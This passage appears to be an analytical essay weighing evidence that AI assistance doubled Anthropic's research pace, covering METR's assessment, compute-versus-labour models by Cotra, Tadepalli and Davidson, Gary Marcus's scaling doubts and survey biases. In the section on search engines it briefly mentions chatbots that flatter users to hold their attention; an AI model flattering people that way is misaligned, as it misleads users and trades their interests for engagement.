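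These conclusions are compatible with much of what the AI100 panel says, because a laboratory can speed up by using its training compute better even as that compute becomes harder to expand. But the panel's emphasis on limits to scaling quickly became outdated. Twelve days after its report came out, OpenAI published the loss curve that showed its pretraining improving much faster in 2026. Shortages of data and compute may have made that improvement expensive, but they didn't prevent it.

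### What a doubling says about compute

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why AI assistance must have made Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast if it doubled the company's overall pace. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Capability depends on training compute and on the methods that make good use of it. Ho's team estimated that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with 0.30 from better methods and data and 0.25 from compute. If the total doubled to 1.10 while compute still added 0.25, methods and data would have to add 0.85, about 2.8 times as much as before. That multiple is within Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3.

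Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, so that

speed of progress in methods = √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its earlier trend, a 2.8-fold gain in speed takes about 8 times (2.8²) as much labour. Because the size of the speed-up is uncertain, Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times. Each new improvement is also harder to find than the last, so Cotra guesses that the speed-up in labour is now about tenfold.

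Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelvefold, but this is weak support. METR (2026) found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff on their use of models provided little evidence about risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and cited its own research showing that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

Cotra's formula can't show whether compute is a bottleneck, because it assumes that extra labour always helps. If progress instead depended on the smaller of labour and experiment compute, and compute was already the smaller, even a hundredfold increase in labour would not speed it up.

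In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), of the research group Forethought, uses METR's finding to test the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth speeds up too. Anthropic's progress sped up about twofold, probably mostly because of AI labour, without faster growth in training compute, which counts against that view. But compute might still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson finds this more plausible, and progress so far would look the same with or without such a cap.

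Six days earlier, Davidson had written that the doubling ruled out strong bottleneck views. The later, more cautious wording is better, partly because training compute is different from the compute used for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Anthropic may have given its researchers many more chips for experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to increase its R&D compute, because researchers who produce ideas faster need more chips to test them. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times experiment compute to the power of 0.45. If AI multiplies labour by four, progress speeds up about 2.1-fold with the same compute and fourfold if compute also quadruples. In the second case, labour supplies 55 per cent of the gain and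 compute 45 per cent, measured in logarithms. Applying that split to METR's 80 per cent reduces the share from AI labour to 44 per cent.

Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from figures on what it used. A shortage of chips, or customers' demand for them, could have kept the increase much smaller. How to divide the credit between compute and AI labour is also partly an accounting choice, since the extra chips helped so much only because AI had made research labour plentiful. Still, if Tadepalli is right, the acceleration is much weaker evidence that Anthropic can do without more compute.

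Davidson adds that compute could also limit progress later if some improvements in method appear only at larger scales, as Gundlach's experiments on the transformer suggest.

AI could also ease a shortage of chips by choosing better experiments. If a model's experiments needed half as much compute as people's to reach the same result, the effect in Cotra's formula would be the same as doubling experiment compute, and methods would improve about 1.4 times as fast with the same chips and labour. But models may not be ready to choose experiments for a whole laboratory. In Epoch AI's trial they tended to rely on their first attempts, and a laboratory also has to decide which problems to use its chips for.

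### Is scale exhausted?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in the New York Times in 2025 that scale alone could not take chatbots much further. Prospect's *Chatbots may not get better. Look at how search engines got worse* (2025) summarises the case. Improvements between recent generations of ChatGPT had been modest, which suggested that progress was following an S-curve, levelling off after a burst. Marcus recommended neurosymbolic methods, which combine neural networks with explicit rules about how the world works.

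Capability measures had sped up the year before, which doesn't fit the broad claim that progress was levelling off. Epoch AI notes that METR's time-horizon benchmark, which tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete, shows a 40 per cent acceleration in October 2024. Anthropic's progress sped up again around the time of Marcus's article.

Marcus was closer to the truth about the limits of scale alone. The gains of 2024 and 2025 came largely with reasoning models and reinforcement learning, while OpenAI's pretraining loss stayed mostly flat. That loss fell quickly in 2026, however, so scaling was not exhausted. Neural networks found OpenAI's recent proofs, though Marcus's supporters could point out that Lean, a system of explicit rules, checked them.

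Prospect adds an argument closer to the behaviour explanation. Web search got worse even though Google's servers and algorithms improved, because spammers and marketers adapted faster. Chatbots might decline similarly, since users spend more time with models that flatter them and marketers are already learning to influence the answers. An owner can also make a chatbot less reliable on purpose. According to Prospect, Grok's answer for the biggest threat to western civilisation changed from misinformation to low fertility rates after Elon Musk objected. These are good reasons to doubt that users will always get a better product, but they have less bearing on capability. Unlike Google, which can't restore an earlier web, a laboratory can restore an earlier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

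### Who answered, when, and with what interests

Expert opinion goes out of date quickly in this field. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey answered before the first reasoning models came out, so their views on data and compute mostly concern an earlier way of building chatbots. They expected AI to take 22 years to reach an even chance of proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, but OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture after three years.

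Small differences in wording also changed the answers considerably. When respondents were asked by what year machines would have a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task, they gave an answer 17 years away. When they were given the years and asked for probabilities, the equivalent answer was 34 years away. Later events can't correct the estimates about inputs, because nobody can rerun a decade with half the funding.

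Selection could also have influenced the results. Only 15 per cent of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and someone can publish at a conference without seeing a leading laboratory's chip budget. Anthropic's employees do see one, but they also have reasons to believe their own tools work well.

Anthropic's commercial interests could favour either reporting that its models are speeding up its research or avoiding such a report. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment came out. Investors might welcome news of a speedup. But the company could be reluctant to report that AI had plausibly caused a doubling of progress, because that is a threshold in its safety policy.

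In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two, though the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. It acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising the redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. These are reasons for caution, but Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.
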